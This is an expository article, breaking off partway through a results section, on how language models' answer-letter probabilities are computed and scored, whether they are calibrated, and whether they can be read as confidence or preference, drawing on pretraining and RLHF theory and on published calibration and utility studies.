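# What a language model's answer probabilities show about its confidence and its preferences

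## How a choice among options becomes a probability

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly computing these probabilities, picking a fragment and adding it to the text. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the next fragment may be just the letter of an answer. The model computes the probability of that letter, called the option probability, before any answer appears.

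On an exam question, researchers take the probability of the letter the model picks as its confidence that the answer is right. On a question with no right answer, such as which of two poems to write or what somebody should do in a moral dilemma, they take it as the strength of a preference. Both uses assume that the probability reflects something about the option, and not just how often its letter or wording appears in similar contexts. This assumption has to be tested, and whether it holds depends a good deal on how the probability is computed.

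### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on how its developers built it, according to *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. All the tokens a model can use make up its vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

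A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. In the notation of Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, L(y; x) is the logit of token y after text x, and the probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x)), with the sum running over every token z in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. If option A's logit is 1.39 higher than option B's, A is about four times as probable as B, because exp(1.39) is about 4. This difference is called the log-odds gap, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It is often more convenient than the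 probabilities themselves because it compares two options without involving the rest of the vocabulary.

### Reading the letters

To get an option probability, a researcher writes out the question, lists the options with letters in front of them, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". A typical question from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". The natural next token after the colon is a letter. One pass through the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so the researcher can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D without the model writing anything.

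The options have to be in the prompt. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains that without a list, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are separate continuations that split the probability of one answer. Labelling each option with a letter avoids this by giving each answer a single short name.

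Suppose the pass gives A a probability of .48, B .12, C .06 and D .04. Those sum to .70. The other .30 lies on tokens that are not answers at all: a line break, perhaps, or the word "The" at the start of an explanation. There are now two candidates for "the probability of A". The raw one is .48. The renormalised one divides by the total of the four letters:

.48 / (.48 + .12 + .06 + .04) = .48 / .70 ≈ .69

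The same division gives .17 for B, .09 for C and .06 for D. A's raw probability is the chance that the model's next token is A, and its renormalised probability is that chance given that the next token is one of the four letters. The log-odds gap between A and B is 1.39 either way, because dividing both probabilities by .70 does not change their ratio.

Renormalising throws some information away. If the letters had held only .07 between them, with A at .048 and the others shrunk in proportion, the renormalised figure for A would still be .69, although the model was almost certainly about to write something else. Hugging Face illustrates this with an invented case in which the right letter ranks first among the four options while the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is the word "Zygote". A scorer that looks only at the four letters marks the answer right, and a scorer that lets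 the model write marks it wrong. Putting a few solved examples in front of the question makes such cases rarer. (Whether the top-ranked letter agrees with the answer a model goes on to write is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

An answer letter has separate tokens with and without a space in front. In Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Both forms mean the same answer, so the .48 for option A should be the sum of the two tokens' probabilities, say .45 on " A" and .03 on "A". *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the Chinchilla model, instead uses a prompt worded so that the model concentrates its prediction on one token rather than spreading it over several nearly identical ones.

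Many evaluations read only one variant, without summing or controlling the others. Which one they read depends on whether the prompt stops at the colon or includes the space after it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 models. Reading the letter together with its space raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 61.5% to 63.9% and changed which model ranked first. On HellaSwag, the choice changed the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11%. A plausible reason is that ordinary text nearly always tokenises the space and the letter as one unit, so prompts that end in a bare space resemble little of the training data.

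Researchers can also score each option by its full text instead of its letter. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to append the option's text to the question, read the probability of each of its tokens given everything before it, and add up the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. This can take one pass through the model per option, while scoring letters takes one pass in total. It also favours short answers. An answer of two tokens at .7 each has a probability of .49, while an answer of six tokens at .8 each has a probability of .26, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing the summed logarithm by the number of tokens ranks the longer answer higher in this example.

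Another correction subtracts the log probability of the same text without the question, or after only "Answer:", from the option's log probability. The difference is how much the question raised the option's probability, so phrases that are common everywhere lose some of their advantage. With full-text scoring, different wordings of the same answer also compete for its probability, a problem known as surface form competition that scoring letters avoids.

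These details can change a benchmark score substantially. Hugging Face ran three scoring programs on the same benchmark with the same models. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored .636 when the program compared the four letters, .637 when the model had to produce the letter, and .488 when the program compared full answers. The smaller Falcon-7B scored higher when the program compared full answers (.350) than when it compared letters (.254). The programs' prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not explain all of the difference. A complete description of "the probability the model gave to option A" therefore specifies the tokens, the prompt and the denominator.

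For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure option probabilities directly. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which in practice always included the answer letters. The interfaces for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models it tested returned none. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the group stopped using token probabilities in its MMLU scores for the same reason and had models write the answer letter instead. One can still estimate an option's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but 100 repetitions give only a rough figure and are too few to distinguish .001 from zero. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from models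 whose weights anyone can download, and these are often smaller than the ones people use.

### Checking the number against an answer key

When a question has a right answer, we can test whether .69 deserves to be called confidence. The usual standard is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of .8, of which 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, since a single answer given at .8 is either right or wrong.

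Take ten answers, each given at 90%, of which seven are right. Confidence is .90, accuracy is .70, and the model is overconfident by .20. To extend this to answers with different confidences, researchers sort them into bins, work out the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

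ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The ECE for the ten answers above is .20. If the model gave ten more answers at 60% and got six right, those answers would form a second bin with no gap, and the ECE would fall to .10. The ECE also depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers.

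Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on whether the letter probabilities are renormalised. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed the ECE of five small models both ways, over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two versions differed by .149 on average. The largest difference was for a Mistral model classifying film reviews, whose ECE was .891 from raw probabilities and .066 from renormalised ones. The raw figure alone would make the model's confidence look worthless, although the renormalised figure is rather good. Karmakar and Chatterjee prefer the renormalised version for comparisons between studies. That seems right for comparing options with one another, provided the total raw probability of the options is also reported, to show whether the model was likely to pick one at all.

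The Brier score is the average over individual answers of (p − outcome)², where p is the confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the example, the seven right answers contribute .01 each and the three wrong ones .81 each, for an average of .25. Always saying .5 would also have scored .25. If the model had said .7 all ten times, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would still have been .21. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the score also rewards sharpness, meaning confidences near 0 or 1 when the facts justify them.

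AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model whose confidence is .9 whenever it is right and .8 whenever it is wrong. Applied to ten answers with seven right, the measures come out like this:

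| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 on all ten | .20 | .25 | .50 |
| .7 on all ten | 0 | .21 | .50 |
| .9 on the seven right, .8 on the three wrong | .31 | .20 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has the worst calibration but the best ranking. It is the best choice for discarding wrong answers, with a threshold at .85. For estimating the risk of relying on an answer, the constant .7 is better, because it matches the average accuracy even though it doesn't distinguish between answers. A finding that option probabilities are miscalibrated therefore leaves open whether they carry information about correctness, and a high AUROC doesn't justify reading .9 as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

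Some miscalibration is easy to repair by adjusting the temperature, a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax is applied. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and a T below 1 moves them further apart, but the order of the options never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising gives the same result, which helps when a company publishes probabilities but no logits. In the four-option example, A's renormalised .69 becomes .47 at T = 2 and .92 at T = 0.5.

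Temperature scaling means choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues found that this one adjustment cut the ECE of an image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that it generally matched or beat methods with many more adjustable numbers. Kadavath and colleagues applied a temperature of 2.5 to a language model trained further on human ratings, which had looked badly overconfident, and this removed most of the overconfidence on three different tests. In cases like these, the options keep their order and the error is mainly in the scale of the probabilities.

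Fitting T requires an answer key, which a question about preferences, such as which poem to write, doesn't have. The order of the options is the same at any temperature, but without an answer key we can't fit T to determine whether a preference "really" has a strength of .47, .69 or .92.

### Confidence, preference and the meaning of .55

The two readings of an option probability differ in what would make them true. On the confidence reading, .69 on A means that the model is right about 69% of the time when it gives that number, and an answer key can refute it. On the preference reading there is nothing for A to be right about. The number is supposed to measure how strongly the model is disposed to choose A over the alternatives. (Preference in this sense implies nothing about feelings.)

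*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) defines the second reading exactly, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same definition. In a scenario with several possible actions, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express choosing it. In principle, this sum covers differences in spacing and paraphrase. Researchers then average the probability over several forms of the question, such as one that asks for A or B and one that asks the model to repeat the action it prefers.

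Averaging across question forms helps, but it can hide disagreement between them. An action's average probability is .65 if three forms each give it .65, but also if they give it 1.0, .9 and .05. In the second case, the model shows hardly any preference and is only reacting to the form of the question. The 2023 study therefore also defines a measure of consistency between question forms.

The ideal probabilities for a model's answers depend on the question. *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark for decisions among options, makes this explicit in its scoring. If exactly one option is correct, the ideal is a probability of 1 on that option. If the text states conditions that imply a 70% chance of success, the ideal is .7 on success and .3 on failure.

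Suppose a model gives .55 to A and .45 to B. On a factual question, this split may reflect doubt, with the evidence slightly favouring A. On a question of taste, it may reflect near-indifference, with the two options about equally attractive. It may also reflect a mixture of writers. A model learns from the writing of many people, and if 55% of those who would write such a passage firmly choose A and the rest firmly choose B, a good forecast of the next token gives A a probability of .55, even though none of them is doubtful or indifferent.

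Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this point with a coin that lands heads with probability .55. A model that continues a story about the toss should give "heads" the probability with which people write it, and they note that models lean towards heads even when the prompt calls the coin fair. A model that has to guess the outcome should give "heads" a probability of 1, since that maximises its chance of being right. Only a model that has to report the coin's bias should give .55, and it would do so by writing the number. They also use the example of the Earth's shape. If a tenth of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that mirrors them gives "flat" a probability of .10, which reflects the share of people who say so and not any scientific uncertainty.

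Wagner and Abend conclude that one should ask a model to state its probabilities in words rather than read them off its tokens. This is hard to fault as a claim about what the token probability is, but the number can still be useful. The scores of the model with .9 on its right answers and .8 on its wrong ones were not true probabilities of anything, yet they separated right from wrong without a mistake. A single .55, however, does not show which of its possible sources produced it. With an answer key, a researcher can collect all the answers given at .55 and count how many are right. Without one, the researcher can only take more measurements, by swapping the options, rewording the question, checking whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, and observing what the model does when it has to act.

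## What training and theory say the probability means

A probability of .55 for an answer option can reflect doubt about which answer is correct, indifference between the options, or differences among the writers of the training text. Knowing how a model was trained narrows down these explanations, because each kind of training adjusts the probabilities towards a different target.

### Forecasting the next letter

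Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is .11 when p is .9, .69 when p is .5 and 2.30 when p is .1. The procedure then changes the model slightly to reduce the penalty. A model with only this training is a base model.

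Suppose the text contains many passages that the model can't tell apart, all ending in "Answer:". A follows in a share q of them, and B follows in the rest. If the model gives A the probability p every time, its average penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This expression is lowest at p = q, so the model does best when the probability it gives A equals how often A follows. If q is .6, the average loss is .673 when p is .6, .696 when p is .7, and .984 when p is .9.

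Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its penalty by moving some probability away from the favoured answer whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. To apply the proof to real models, they must assume that ordinary training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is fairly modest, since the model may still be far from the best possible forecaster.

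The argument also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. This is trivial for a lettered multiple-choice question, because the answer is the next token. It is much harder when the model reasons for a page first. Nakkiran and colleagues find that both reasoning before the answer and reward-based chat training break calibration.

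Calibration also holds only for the collection of text over which the penalties balance out. A model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about biology and still be calibrated over both together. A model can also be calibrated without knowing much. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that giving each of four answer letters 25% on every question produces an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters.

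### When the forecast is the chance of being right

The frequency q is how often a letter appears in text, which equals the chance that the letter is correct only if the letters in such text are correct. Suppose A is the right answer to 80% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. If the answers in the model's training text came from answer keys, the best forecast for A is .80. If half came from answer keys and half from a forum whose members chose A only 40% of the time, the best forecast is .60, although A is still right 80% of the time.

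Wagner and Abend derive the conditions from what the writer of the text knew and wanted. If the writer saw the outcome and always reports it, the probability of the report equals the probability of the event. The two differ when writers leave out what is obvious. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. If the writer did not see the outcome and has to guess, the two match only if the writer's estimate is correct and the writer guesses at random in proportion to it. A writer who wants to be right would instead always name the most likely outcome, and a model that predicts the text well would give that guess a probability close to 1.

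So a small change to the prompt can change the ideal probability. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should match how often people continue the phrase with "are". If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should be near 1 because it is the one best answer.

Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers call overconfidence is a category error. This seems right about models trained to give their own best answer, but not about a base model reading an exam. An honest answer key is written by someone who knew the answers, so it fits Wagner and Abend's case of a writer who saw the outcome and reports it. The model often can't determine the answer, so its best forecast has to be spread over the letters the key might contain, and that spread measures its uncertainty.

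A question of taste has no correct answer to predict, so the model's probability for an answer reflects the mix of writers in its training data. It is a poor measure of how common an opinion is even among those writers, because some groups write far more than others and nobody has weighted the sample to correct for this.

After this first stage, developers usually train the model on example replies to instructions. The penalty stays the same, so an option's probability now estimates how likely its letter is to appear in a reply like those the developers collected.

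### What reward training adds

Chat models usually go through another stage, in which the target is no longer a forecast. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply y a score r(y) that accounts for the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. To stop it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

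average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new model's distribution over replies, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The best π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

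where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the quantity above, which then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

For two options, the formula is easier to read as a log-odds gap:

trained gap = reference gap + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The reference gap is how much more likely A was than the alternative before this stage, for any reason, such as a more common wording or a letter the model picks more often. The other term is how much better A scores with the reward model. The option probability depends only on their sum, so it doesn't show how much each term contributes.

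*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how the reward depends on the raters' preferences. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the standard way of fitting a reward model gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the optimum gives A a probability proportional to π_ref(A) × p^(1/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

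If the reference model gives A and B .5 each, 60% of raters prefer A, and β = .1, the reward difference is ln(.6/.4) = .405. Dividing that by β gives a gap of 4.05 in log probability, or odds of about 58 to 1. Slocum and colleagues' formula gives the same result. Since .6^10 is .00605 and .4^10 is .000105, A gets .00605/(.00605 + .000105), or 98.3%. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one option, and it gets 99.9999%. They put the usual range of β at .01 to .1. At β = .01, a majority of 51% is enough to give the favoured option a probability of 98%.

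The reference probability matters just as much:

| Reference probability of A | Raters who prefer A | Probability of A after training, β = .1 |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | 60% | .98 |
| .98 | 50% | .98 |
| .10 | 60% | .87 |
| .02 | 60% | .54 |

The first two rows end at the same number for different reasons. In the first, it comes entirely from the raters' preference for A. In the second, the raters were evenly split, but A was already the more likely string at the start. In the last row, the raters favour A as much as in the first, yet the model appears to have almost no preference.

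Raising the temperature doesn't separate the two causes. Dividing the logits by 10 undoes the division by β and turns the .98 in the first row back into .60, the raters' split. But it also turns the .98 in the second row into .60, where the raters were split 50 to 50. If training has reached the optimum, subtracting the reference gap from the trained gap and multiplying by β gives the difference in reward. This requires access to both models and the value of β, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

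Even the difference in reward is ambiguous. A 60% share may mean that 60% of raters firmly prefer A, or that every rater finds the two about equal and leans slightly towards A. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the dataset they use, and that much of this is probably noise. Their formula amplifies a majority that arose by chance as much as one that reflects a real preference.

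Rewarding correct answers instead of popular ones teaches a model to favour the better answer, but its probability can still exaggerate how much better that answer is. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A is right on 60% of the questions that the model can't tell apart. A's average reward is then .6 and B's is .4. With even priors and β = .1, the log-odds of A over B are (.6 − .4)/.1 = 2, so the model gives A a probability of .88 even though A is right only 60% of the time.

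These figures describe an optimum that real training only approaches, so they should not be used to predict a particular chatbot's probabilities. Raters also mostly compare whole replies, not the letters A and B, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the exaggeration still spreads to multiple-choice questions, with models heavily favouring one letter whether or not it is right. Slocum and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the form of the penalty, which uses one number, β, to control both how closely the model follows the reference model and how widely it spreads its answers. They propose a separate setting for the spread. At one value of this setting, the model reproduces the raters' split, still weighted by the reference model.

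### Any logits can pass for utilities

Economists have a different route from choice probabilities to preferences. In a random utility model, a chooser gives each option a fixed utility plus a random shock and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a language model's choice of token has exactly this form. Give each token i the total

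U_i = u_i + τ × ε_i

where u_i is its logit, τ is the temperature and ε_i is an independent shock from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel shock falls below a value e is exp(−exp(−e)).

Token i wins if every other token j has a shock below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. For a given ε_i, the chance of this for one rival is

exp(−exp(−ε_i) × exp((u_j − u_i)/τ))

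The shocks are independent, so the chance of beating all rivals is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. Averaging over all values of ε_i, with the Gumbel density exp(−ε_i) × exp(−exp(−ε_i)) as the weight, gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−ε_i) × exp(−K × exp(−ε_i)) dε_i, where K = Σ exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

The sum K runs over all tokens, including i, whose term comes from the density. Substituting t = exp(−ε_i) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt, which equals 1/K. This is exp(u_i/τ) / Σ exp(u_j/τ), the softmax at temperature τ.

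The proof is correct, but it works for any logits. For any list of positive probabilities, setting u_i = τ ln p_i gives a random utility model that fits perfectly, so a perfect fit to a single prompt is no evidence of a preference. Fitted this way, a language model completing "The cat sat on the" has a higher utility for "mat" than for "chair". Or suppose a language model chooses between a poem about the sea and a poem about a city, and gives A a probability of .80 whichever poem is listed as A. Each prompt fits the theorem exactly, but the sea has the higher utility in one and the city in the other.

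Buchanan and Foster accept this. To get from logits to preferences they add an assumption:

u_i(x) = κ × V_i(x) + ζ(x)

V_i is the utility of the option behind token i in prompt x, κ is a scale that stays the same across prompts, and ζ is a constant that all tokens in a prompt share. They stress that a stable V doesn't follow from the architecture of a language model and has to be tested across prompts. (Their models pass some of the tests and fail others.)

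The shock also means something different here than in models of human choice. When Daniel McFadden developed this kind of model in the 1970s, the shock stood for everything about a person's choice that the economist couldn't observe. In a language model, the logits are observable and the shock is only the randomness of sampling, which the user controls. With the temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the option with the highest logit, so the .55 in this representation doesn't describe indecision.

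### What would make it a preference

People who think language models may have preferences disagree about what a preference requires beyond answer probabilities. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) require a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. They also require the choice to have consequences, so a model that picks the shorter of two lists to alphabetise then has to alphabetise it. They compare this to economics experiments that pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to choose what they really want.

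The comparison is a little strained, because having to do a task is a stake only for a model that prefers some tasks to others, and the experiment is meant to find out whether any model does. But the design does attach a consequence to the letter the model chooses, which a questionnaire doesn't.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for structure across many choices. Their forced-choice prompts describe two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and ask which the model would prefer. They call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the model ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and transitive if a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A utility function can summarise coherent preferences by giving every outcome a number, with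 higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

They too use a random utility model, but theirs can fail. Each outcome o gets a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 outcomes there are 1,000 numbers to fit and 124,750 possible pairs to account for. An outcome must keep the same mean and variance whatever it is up against, so a model that chose haphazardly would fit badly. Buchanan and Foster's theorem has no such constraint, because each prompt can have its own logits.

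A utility function on its own only ranks options. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 10 and 1,000. Any claim that a model prefers X "much more" comes from the assumed form of the noise, which is a reason to trust the fitted ranking more than the fitted distances between utilities.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) think that coherence over a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test of real values. They write that philosophers often remark how easy it is to represent such preferences with a utility function. They think real values should also extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a 10% fall in global poverty to owning a kayak should also prefer a 20% fall to the kayak. They take statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compare every version with the same 30 other statements.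 A coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

This is a harder test because the order of the versions comes from outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues can fit any ranking a model has. Ajayi and colleagues need to know in advance which version is better, so they drop subjects such as books and films, where more isn't clearly better. A model with coherent values could also fail their test by missing the difference between two versions.

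All three positions concern the preferences of a single chooser. Ajayi and colleagues contrast this with a view they attribute to Murray Shanahan and co-authors (2023), on which a language model has no single stable identity and is more like a superposition of a vast number of possible characters. On this view, an option's probability is an average over characters, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. Suppose one character picks A with probability .95 and another with probability .15. If the prompt makes them equally likely, A's probability is .55. If a change of tone makes the first character four times as likely as the second, A's probability rises to .79, even though each character's own probability of picking A is unchanged.

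This view makes coherence harder to interpret. Suppose the model could answer as any of three equally likely characters, who rank three outcomes as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each character's preferences are transitive, but two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X, so the model's probabilities form a cycle. A cycle in the probabilities therefore doesn't show that the preferences behind them are incoherent. However, Ajayi and colleagues cite work suggesting that a persona can correspond to stable representations inside the model. If chat training makes one persona dominant, it may be reasonable to look for a single chooser, at least in settings where that persona persists.

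### What would make it a confidence

An answer key can show that option probabilities are calibrated, but not whether they are the model's own degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that the usual methods may not measure credences even if models have them.

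Their objection to option probabilities is that a probability belongs to a token and a credence belongs to a proposition. Something has to connect the two, and they try three principles on the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

- The credence is the probability of "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" express the same answer.
- The credence is the total probability of all affirmative tokens. But some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the credences for yes and no don't add up to 1.
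- The credence is the affirmative total divided by the affirmative and negative totals together. But this ignores "probably" and "unsure", which aren't irrelevant at all.

The last of these is the same quantity as the renormalised option probability. A reply such as "probably" is a problem for it because the reply involves two degrees of confidence. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, the 12% is the probability of that reply, but the word "probably" also expresses a degree of confidence in the proposition, and there is no clear way to combine the two. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the probabilities, although the proposition is the same.

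Lettered options largely avoid the problem of synonyms, but the probabilities still depend on wording. The options also leave out "unsure", so they hide one of the attitudes that Keeling and Street say a measure of confidence should include.

Temperature is another difficulty, because a user can make the same model look more or less confident by changing it. Keeling and Street suggest that the natural temperature for reading the probabilities is the one used in training, typically 1. This seems right for a base model, since its forecasts receive the lowest penalty at temperature 1. It is less convincing for a chat model, whose probabilities at temperature 1 already reflect any sharpening from the developers' choice of β.

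An option probability can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Keeling and Street's objections apply to the stronger claim that a probability of .69 on A measures how strongly the model believes A. Calibration alone can't establish that claim because, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

### Four tests

Four kinds of comparison between measurements each rule out a different rival explanation of an option probability.

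**Same choice under relabelling.** If the probability reflects the option itself, it should follow the option when its letter or position changes. Buchanan and Foster check this by putting the same investment behind both A and B, so that each letter should get half the probability. When the options differ, one can swap them and compare. Suppose the logit gap between A and B is 1.4 with the sea poem as A and .6 with the city poem as A. Half the difference, .4, is the part that follows the sea poem, and half the sum, 1.0, is the part that stays with the letter A. The sea poem's probability was .80 in the first order, but it is .60 once the letter's effect is removed. Averaging over the two orders can mislead, because a model that always picks A chooses each poem half the time and so looks indifferent between the poems when it has ignored them.

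**Agreement with other outputs.** A model that gives B .90 should usually write B when it answers freely, and perhaps say that it is fairly sure. Some kinds of agreement are not evidence, such as counts of the answers to the same question asked many times at temperature 1, which only estimate the option probability again. Disagreement is not always a mistake, either. On Wagner and Abend's account, a model can reasonably put .99 on its best guess and write that the guess has a 60% chance of being right.

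**Coherence across choices.** A model's preferences between pairs of options should fit into a single ranking, and adding an irrelevant third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. For confidence, the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1. A model whose preferences go in a circle could pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option it started with. But coherence doesn't show what a ranking is based on, since a model that always picked the option with more words would also rank options consistently.

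**Influence on action.** We ordinarily think people's beliefs and preferences help cause what they do. If a model's option probabilities reflect beliefs or preferences, they should therefore predict which task it takes up, how well it works or when it asks for help. Having the model carry out its choice straight away, as Wang and colleagues do, partly tests this. But the model may only be continuing its own text, since a reply that begins by choosing the short list will naturally go on to sort it. A stricter test measures the choice in one conversation and the behaviour in another, where the model has no earlier answer to follow.

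## Calibration on questions with a correct answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers don't need a theory of how training affected a model's option probabilities to test whether they are calibrated. In these tests, base models have mostly been well calibrated and chat models poorly calibrated, although many chat models' probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Base models

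The best-known result showing good calibration comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), LogiQA (logic), QuALITY (long reading passages) and every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy on all of these tests, including the ones on which it scored poorly.

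Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case. Putting five solved examples in the prompt also improved calibration. The examples came from the tests themselves, so they showed the model what kind of question to expect as well as how to format the answer. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where an option can take more than one token, and when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

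Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench. This suggests that larger models, which also get more answers right, are not calibrated because they know more. The finding fits the forecasting account of training, on which a model can be calibrated on a subject it knows little about.

In another format, the prompt contains one proposed answer, and the model has to say whether it is true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range in this format but overconfident near 0 and 1. The overconfidence near 1 is a practical problem because anyone who wants to use answers without checking them will pick the ones with probabilities around .99.

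The same paper includes a short experiment on a reward-trained model whose overconfidence mostly disappeared at a temperature of 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reward training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could undo. Most people now use models with a lot of this training, so the 2022 result on base models is weak evidence about the chatbots they talk to.

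### Chat models

Plaut and colleagues ran the largest comparison of chat models, testing 15, from the 7-billion-parameter Falcon to GPT-4o, on five sets of questions: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to). They drew up to 6,000 questions from each set and asked each one in two wordings, for a total of 642,210 prompts across all the models. They told the models to reply with only a letter and a full stop, then recorded the probability of the letter in each reply, without rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1.

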